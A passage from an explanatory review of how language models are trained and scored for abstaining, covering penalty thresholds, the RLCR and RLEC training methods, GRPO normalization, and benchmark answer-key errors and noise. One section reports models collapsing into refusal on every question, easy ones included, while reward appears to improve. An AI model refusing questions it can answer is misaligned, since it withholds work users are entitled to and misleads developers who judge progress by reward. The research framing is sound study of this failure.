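Their other two strategies took the decision whether to answer away from the model. In one, the model stated a confidence and a program compared it with $t$. This strategy's training reward averaged the scores over all thresholds. With equal weights, this is the RLCR reward from the earlier section. The other strategy took the confidence from the critic, a second network that some training methods use to predict the reward, so the model did not have to state one.

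These worked much better. On BeyondAIME, another set of hard mathematics problems, the option to abstain raised the ratio of right to wrong answers by 0.81 on a logarithmic scale for the researchers' small model and by 0.21 for GPT-5. On SimpleQA, which was unlike anything in its training, the small model's calibration error was similar to that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. The result shows that a model can learn to report a usable confidence, but not whether it can learn to apply a threshold itself.

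### How training can collapse into refusal

Mohamadi and colleagues also trained models on logic puzzles, and the model trained with a wrong-answer penalty of 20 ended up abstaining on every puzzle. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen even when the model could have earned a higher expected reward by answering many of the questions.

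Suppose the model answers a question with probability $P$, and its answer has a chance $q$ of being right. A single adjustable number inside the model, $v$, sets $P$ through the usual S-shaped logistic curve. The effect of a small change in $v$ on the expected reward is

$$P(1-P)\,\bigl[(1+\lambda)q-\lambda\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is the expected score for answering. It is negative when $q$ is below the threshold, so training lowers $P$ on those questions. The factor in front falls from 0.25 when $P$ is 0.5 to about 0.001 when $P$ is 0.001, so learning nearly stops once the model almost always abstains.

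Problems arise when questions share parameters, as they do in any neural network. In the 100-question example, answering everything at λ = 3 averages −0.68 points per question, so the fastest way to raise the reward is to answer less often in every group. The model then also stops answering the first two groups, which are worth answering. Once those two groups are the only ones where a change would raise the reward, $P$ may be too small for training to restore those answers. The average reward has by then risen from −0.68 to 0, so a developer watching it would see steady progress.

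Developers usually add a term that pulls the model back toward its original behaviour. Che and colleagues proved that the usual form of this term contains the same factor, $P(1-P)$, so it weakens just when it is needed. The collapse happens only if answering every question loses points on average. At λ = 1, the model in the example would not collapse, because its average accuracy of 58% exceeds the 50% threshold.

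They tested the account on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard factual questions. On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model was still right on 94% to 97% of them. When they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, then recovered after more than 6,000.

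They argue that it is safer to make the model answer every question in training and state a confidence, and to apply the threshold only when people use it. Trained this way, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. They recommend a reward that gives correctness more weight than RLCR does, because RLCR gives a model no incentive to improve if it is always wrong and always reports zero confidence.

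### Why the stated threshold had no effect

He and colleagues traced the failure of random thresholds to a step in GRPO, the training algorithm that Wu, Liu and colleagues used. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If a group contains only two different rewards, the normalized values don't depend on how far apart those rewards were.

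For example, in a group of four right and four wrong responses, a wrong answer loses 0.11 points at a threshold of 10% and 9 points at 90%. After the division, the right answers get +1 and the wrong ones −1 in both cases, so the model gets the same training signal whatever threshold the prompt gives. Only groups that include right answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserve the difference between thresholds, and these were rare and became rarer during training. Che and colleagues similarly derived that, for models that seldom answer, the division turns every penalty into a penalty of 1, which moves the threshold to 50%.

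RLEC, the method He and colleagues propose, omits the division, so the responses in the group above get ±0.56 at a threshold of 10% and ±5 at 90%. This restores the signal but lets the strictest thresholds dominate. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average penalty is infinite. RLEC therefore multiplies all three rewards by $(1-t)^b$, which leaves the best decision unchanged, and raises $b$ steadily from 0 to 1 during training.

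Both changes mattered. When the division was restored, the model again abstained equally often at every threshold. With $b$ fixed at 0, it learned to tell thresholds apart early, but its abstention rate swung sharply. With $b$ fixed at 1, it never learned to tell them apart. This may be because a group of right and wrong answers at $b=1$ gives ±0.5 at every threshold, so the threshold matters only in groups that already contain abstentions.

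The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 30,000 mathematics and HotpotQA questions, with thresholds up to 90%. As the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the smaller model's abstention rate across the eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with ordinary rewards, with TruthRL or with the earlier random-threshold method hardly changed as the threshold rose. RLEC reduced ability only slightly. When the smaller model had to answer every question, it got 57.4% right after RLEC training, compared with 58.2% after ordinary training.

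On AIME problems, the larger pattern held when the threshold changed by one percentage point at a time, and it continued up to a threshold of 95%, beyond the range used in training. Using a program to apply thresholds to an RLCR model's confidence gave coarser control, because that model stated its confidence only in steps of 10 points.

RLEC mainly moves the model along its risk-coverage curve. With the 30-billion-parameter model, RLEC's curve was close to RLCR's, slightly better when questions were weighted equally and slightly worse when benchmarks were weighted equally. But RLEC could reach lower coverage than RLCR, which is useful when wrong answers carry a very large penalty.

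### Do the later results overturn the earlier ones?

The training studies differ in their models, questions and thresholds:

| Study | Model | Thresholds in training | Questions | Response to the stated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohamadi and colleagues, one model for all penalties | Qwen3.5-4B | Five, from 0 to 91% | Mathematics | Consistent but weak |
| Wu, Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0 to 100% | Mathematics | Almost none |
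| He and colleagues | Qwen3, 4B and 30B | 0 to 90% | Mathematics and HotpotQA | Clear |
| *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* | OLMo 3 7B | Two, later four | Short factual questions | Inconsistent with two, clearer with four |

He and colleagues overturn the conclusion that one small model can't learn to follow many thresholds. They reproduced the earlier failure with their own model and data, then got a clear response after changing the training method, so an easier test can't explain the difference. Their success doesn't contradict the prompting studies, whose models had no training of this kind. It suggests that those models lacked training in using a threshold more than the capacity to use one.

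A model can follow the stated threshold and still fall short of that accuracy. At a stated threshold of 90%, the 4-billion-parameter RLEC model got about 81% of its answers right. The break-even accuracy at λ = 9 is also 90%, so on these averages the model would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

The shortfall was largest on factual recall. On SimpleQA Verified, the 30-billion-parameter model got 8.3% right when it had to answer every question. Its published results imply that when it could abstain, about 9% of its answers were right across stated thresholds from 10% to 90%. It abstained on many questions, but it was hardly more accurate on the ones it answered than on the ones it skipped. Its risk-coverage curve there was nearly flat, and a model with a flat curve can't reach a demanding accuracy target at any coverage.

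In the OLMo experiment, from November 2026, a model trained at two thresholds didn't reliably follow others. A version trained at four thresholds answered less as the threshold rose but still failed a test the researcher had set in advance, mainly because its decisions on individual questions often departed from the rule it had trained on. A model can therefore answer less often as the threshold rises and still choose poorly which questions to answer.

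## Which penalties can a benchmark measure reliably?

A test designer can set any penalty for a wrong answer, but a heavy one gives a meaningful score only if the answer key has very few mistakes and the test has many questions. Exams for people often use a light penalty, just large enough that blind guessing gains nothing on average.

### Penalties that cancel guessing

On a question with $k$ options, a blind guess is right with probability $1/k$, so its expected score is

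$$\frac{1}{k}-\lambda\,\frac{k-1}{k},$$

which is zero when λ = 1/(k − 1). By the threshold formula, this penalty implies $t = 1/k$.

GATE, India's entrance exam for postgraduate engineering courses, uses this penalty. According to IIT Madras' *question paper pattern* for 2027, a wrong answer to a one-mark multiple-choice question loses a third of a mark, which fits the four options Careers360 describes. Questions with a numerical answer have no penalty, and a blind guess at those is almost never right. The older SAT took off a quarter of a point, the matching penalty for five options. The Los Angeles Times' *SAT overhaul to make essay optional, end penalty for wrong answers* (2014) reported the College Board's decision to drop it.

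This penalty makes blind guessing pointless, but it never makes abstaining better than answering, because the most likely of the $k$ options always has a probability of at least $1/k$, as in the proof about binary grading. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, using Spain's medical residency exam, where a right answer earns 3 points and a wrong one loses 1. They ran four open models on 1,552 questions and had a program withhold an answer if the model had been right less than 25% of the time at similar confidence on other years' exams. Withholding never raised the score, because even the least confident answers were right more than 25% of the time.

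If no model abstains, every penalty ranks the models by accuracy. A heavier penalty doesn't change this if the models still answer every question, as all 11 models that Mohamadi and colleagues tested on MedQA did.

### Comparing scoring schemes

*Check The Scoreboard* (August 2026) compared ordinary accuracy with six scoring schemes from education research. It tested 31 models on 1,000 questions from each of three multiple-choice benchmarks, and the prompts stated how answers would be scored. The table shows how closely each scheme's ranking of the models matched the accuracy ranking on ARC, a set of school science questions. A value of 1 means the order was identical.

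| Change from the standard accuracy test | Rank agreement |
|---|---|
| Numbers instead of letters for the options | 0.98 |
| Shuffled options | 0.96 |
| Confidence-based marking | 0.95 |
| Negative marking, λ = 1/(k − 1) | 0.94 |
| Rephrased instructions | 0.93 |
| Answering until correct | 0.86 |
| A probability for every option | 0.86 |
| Eliminating wrong options | 0.80 |

Negative marking changed the ranking no more than rewording the instructions did, and some of the change came from the wording of the negative-marking prompt. On MMLU, a broader test of college subjects, Llama 3.1 405B scored 68.9% on accuracy and 79.6% under negative marking. A penalty can't raise the score of a fixed set of answers, so the negative-marking prompt must have changed the answers. The rephrased prompt, which had no penalty, raised the same model's score to 79.4%.

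Confidence-based marking has stricter thresholds. The model chooses a confidence level for each answer, which sets the score for being right or wrong: low earns 1 point or 0, medium earns 2 or loses 2, and high earns 3 or loses 6. Medium has a higher expected score than low when the answer has more than a 67% chance of being right, and high has the highest above 80%. But most models got over 90% of the ARC questions right and usually stated high confidence, so these thresholds rarely separated the models. To separate them, a test needs questions on which their chances of being right fall on both sides of the threshold.

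The larger changes in ranking came from schemes that test other skills, such as ruling out wrong options or correcting a mistake after feedback. Trouble with unusual response formats probably contributed. GLM-4.6 fell from 14th to 30th when it had to give a probability for every option, and that drop accounts for over a third of the difference between that scheme's ranking and the accuracy ranking.

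### Penalties based on harm

A penalty can instead reflect how much harm an error does. One way to set it is to ask how sure someone would need to be before acting. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, use this approach for medical tests. If a man would have a prostate biopsy when his risk of cancer is 20% or more, but not below that, he is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Their score, net benefit, is

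$$\frac{\text{true positives}}{n}-\frac{\text{false positives}}{n}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t},$$

for $n$ patients. This is the penalised score with an unnecessary biopsy in place of a wrong answer.

The penalty here is only 0.25, because the biopsy does much less harm than the missed cancer. For a drug dose, a wrong answer may do more harm than no answer. A nurse who would act on an answer only if it were 99% certain applies a penalty of 99, about 300 times GATE's.

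A single test may need both low and high penalties. Lei and colleagues vary the penalty by question. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol's readiness to answer gave it an advantage over Gemini 3.6 Flash in subjects where errors were minor, but led to larger losses where errors were serious.

### Mistakes in the answer key

At a threshold of 99%, even a few wrong reference answers can ruin the test. Suppose a share η of them are wrong, and that this share is the same whatever the model's confidence. If the grader otherwise makes no mistakes, a truly correct answer earns credit with probability 1 − η. An answer whose chance of being true is $p$ then earns credit with probability $p(1-\eta)$, so answering pays only when

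$$p>\frac{t}{1-\eta}.$$

Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty. If each of these makes a correct answer count as wrong, the thresholds shift as follows:

| Penalty λ | Stated threshold | Confidence actually needed | Score of a model that is always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.515 | 94 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.773 | 88 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.928 | 70 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0.979 | 40 |
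| 99 | 0.99 | No answer is worth giving | −200 |

Above a threshold of 97%, or a penalty of about 32, even a model that knows every answer should abstain on every question. In general, the largest usable penalty is (1 − η)/η.

As a model becomes more cautious, errors in the answer key also make up a larger share of its apparent errors. If 99% of its answers are correct, the test marks about 4% of them wrong, and three-quarters of those apparent errors come from the key.

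The 3% comes from a check in which a third person answered 1,000 randomly chosen questions. The automatic grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. On inspection, 15 were right, 13 were the person's mistakes, and 28 were due to problems with the question or its reference answer. For example, reputable websites give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the naval reserve. With 28 cases in 1,000, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 4%, which puts the heaviest usable penalty between roughly 25 and 50. A faulty question doesn't always cause a correct answer to be marked wrong, since a model may happen to give the version in the reference answer.

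The 15 right answers that the grader rejected, about 1.6% of the person's right answers, have the same effect as errors in the key. Adding them to the 2.8% of faulty questions raises the confidence needed at λ = 9 to about 0.94 and lowers the heaviest usable penalty to about 22. Haas and colleagues give a similar case from numerical questions. The original grader rejected 8,333 as the number of UN volunteers on certain missions because the reference answer was 8,282.

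Other benchmarks have more errors. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites an average error rate of 6.49% for MMLU and 57% for its small virology section. If every faulty question led to a correct answer being marked wrong, the heaviest usable penalty would be about 14 points per wrong answer for MMLU as a whole. For virology it would be 0.75, so even a one-point penalty would be too severe.

Choosing hard questions can raise the share that are faulty. Suppose 3% of the reference answers are wrong, and a model is marked wrong on all of those questions and on half of the sound ones. Keeping only the questions marked wrong raises the faulty share to 5.8%. When Haas and colleagues built SimpleQA Verified, they favoured questions that three leading models missed. They then dropped 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions (12%) because the questions were ambiguous or the sources disagreed.

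### Wrong answers that earn credit

A grader that accepts some wrong answers shifts the threshold the other way. If it accepts a share α of them, the chance of earning credit is $p(1-\eta)+(1-p)\alpha$, and answering pays when

$$p>\frac{t-\alpha}{1-\eta-\alpha}.$$

With a perfect key and α = 3%, a stated threshold of 0.9 drops to 0.897, and one of 0.5 drops to 0.485. If the stated threshold $t$ is below α, even an answer that has no chance of being correct is worth giving.

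Equal rates of wrongly rejecting true answers and wrongly accepting false ones cancel only at a threshold of 50%. When both rates are 3%, the confidence needed at $t=0.9$ rises to 0.926, because answers with a 90% chance of being true include nine that could be wrongly rejected for every one that could be wrongly accepted.

Wrong answers can also earn credit when the model and the key share a mistake. This could happen on SimpleQA because Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of its 4,326 questions, and many models have learned from it. The manual check of 300 grades found two disagreements, but the sample is too small to rule out an error rate of 2%. That rate would matter little at λ = 1 but a lot at λ = 9.

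### Too few questions

The score also depends on which questions the test happens to include. If a model gets a share $c$ right and a share $e$ wrong on $N$ questions, the standard error of its penalised score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{c+\lambda^2e-(c-\lambda e)^2}{N}}.$$

For a model with 50% right and 5% wrong, this gives, in points per 100 questions:

| Penalty λ | Score | Standard error, 4,326 questions | Standard error, 1,000 questions |
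|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 45 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 35 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 9 | 5 | 3.2 | 6.7 |
| 99 | −445 | 33 | 69 |

At λ = 9, the 95% interval on the full SimpleQA set is about ±6 points, so a score of 5 is statistically indistinguishable from the 0 a model would get by always abstaining. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 45,000 questions, compared with 3,500 at λ = 1.

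A heavier penalty also widens the gap between models, so comparisons get worse only up to a point. As the penalty grows, they depend almost entirely on the number of wrong answers. If two models get 4% and 5% of the questions wrong, the difference is about 2.2 standard errors on 4,326 questions and 1.1 on 1,000, treating the two results as independent.

The noise grows much more slowly if the model responds to the penalty. On a test of 4,326 questions with the same mix as the 100-question example, a model that answers three of the five groups would have a standard error of 1.1 points at λ = 1 and 4.9 at λ = 9. If it answered only the first group at λ = 9, as it should, the standard error would be 1.5. Stating the penalty in the prompt can therefore make scores under a heavy penalty less noisy, provided the models act on it.

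The medical simulations by Vickers and colleagues show the same thing, because their cutoff moves with the threshold. In samples of 385 men, the middle 90% of net benefit estimates spanned 0.036 at a threshold of 15% and 0.039 at 60%. But the net benefit fell from 0.159 to 0.055, so the uncertainty was much larger relative to the net benefit at 60%.

Researchers who study exams disagree about how heavy a penalty should be. Espinosa and Gardeazabal, in *Optimal Correction for Guessing in Multiple-Choice Tests*, simulated students who choose when to guess and found that the best penalty is relatively high. A high penalty puts cautious students at a disadvantage, but it prevents a larger measurement error because students leave blanks instead of making guesses that add noise to their scores. *Empirical Option Weights for Multiple-Choice Items* notes that Budescu and Bo reached the opposite conclusion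 with a similar model. A high penalty doesn't reduce this noise for language models that answer every question regardless of the penalty.

Repeating a benchmark with the same questions measures how much a model's answers vary, but not the sampling error from the choice of questions. Jackson and colleagues repeated AA-Omniscience ten times for several models, and the scores had a standard deviation below 0.005, presumably on a scale from −1 to 1. For Claude 4.1 Opus, which got 36% right and about 31% wrong, the standard error from the choice of 6,000 questions is about 0.011.

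### Hedged and partly right answers

SimpleQA's three grades ("correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted") fit a response that names one answer or declines. A hedged response such as "probably James, but please check" is harder to grade, because the user may check before relying on it. If James is wrong and the penalty is 9, grading the response "incorrect" instead of "not attempted" lowers the score by 9 points.

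Multiple-choice tests can give partial knowledge its own score. In one scheme from *Check The Scoreboard*, the model lists the options it believes are wrong. It earns 1/(k − 1) for each wrong option it eliminates and loses 1 point if it eliminates the right one. Eliminating an option that has a probability $q$ of being right gains points on average when

$$\frac{1-q}{k-1}-q>0,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad q<\frac{1}{k}.$$

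Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Its expected score is 0.2 if it picks one of the two likelier options under ordinary negative marking, and 0.4 if it eliminates the two unlikely ones under elimination scoring. Elimination scoring gives the model credit for narrowing down the answer, but each question then involves up to four decisions, so a single coverage figure can't describe what the model did.

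### Long responses

A long response such as a biography can contain dozens of claims, some right and some wrong, so researchers score its parts separately.

*First, do NOHARM* (2025) scores medical advice. Experts rate possible actions from 1 to 9 for appropriateness, and ratings further from 5 carry more weight. An automatic grader records whether the response covers each action fully, partly or not at all. Recommending a harmful action and omitting a necessary one both lower the score, so saying less does not necessarily protect it. The final score is a weighted F1 and, like SimpleQA's F-score, has no fixed penalty.

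*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) draws risk-coverage curves for long responses. The method splits a response into single claims and asks the model how confident it is in each. For each doubtful claim, the model writes vaguer versions. The system keeps the most specific version whose confidence exceeds a cutoff, or drops the claim if none does. Risk is the share of claims without support in Wikipedia, and coverage is the share of the original information that remains.

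The researchers measure information by how far a claim narrows the possibilities. Wikidata, a public database, lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. The information in "born in London" is

$$1-\frac{\log 20{,}313}{\log 12{,}352{,}844}\approx0.39,$$

compared with 0.28 for "born in England". The vaguer claim keeps about 70% of the information.

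On biographies, making doubtful claims vaguer gave an area under the risk-coverage curve that was 21% lower on average than deleting them, across five models. For GPT-5.2 it was 36% lower. (The comparison covers only the coverage levels that both methods reached.)

Goren and colleagues let the user set a target risk instead of a penalty, but a penalty could also determine how specific a claim should be. Suppose a claim earns its information value if it is right and loses λ if it is wrong, and a model is 80% sure that someone was born in London and 90% sure that they were born in England. The expected scores are 0.31 − 0.2λ for London and 0.25 − 0.1λ for England, so "born in England" scores higher once λ exceeds about 0.6.

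Errors in automatic fact-checking limit how heavy such a penalty can be. On 500 claims that people had also labelled, the researchers' fact-checker had a precision of 0.922 and a recall of 0.905. If recall refers to true claims, the checker rejects 9.5% of them. By the formula for errors in the key, a penalty above about 9.5 would then make it better to omit even a claim that is certainly true.
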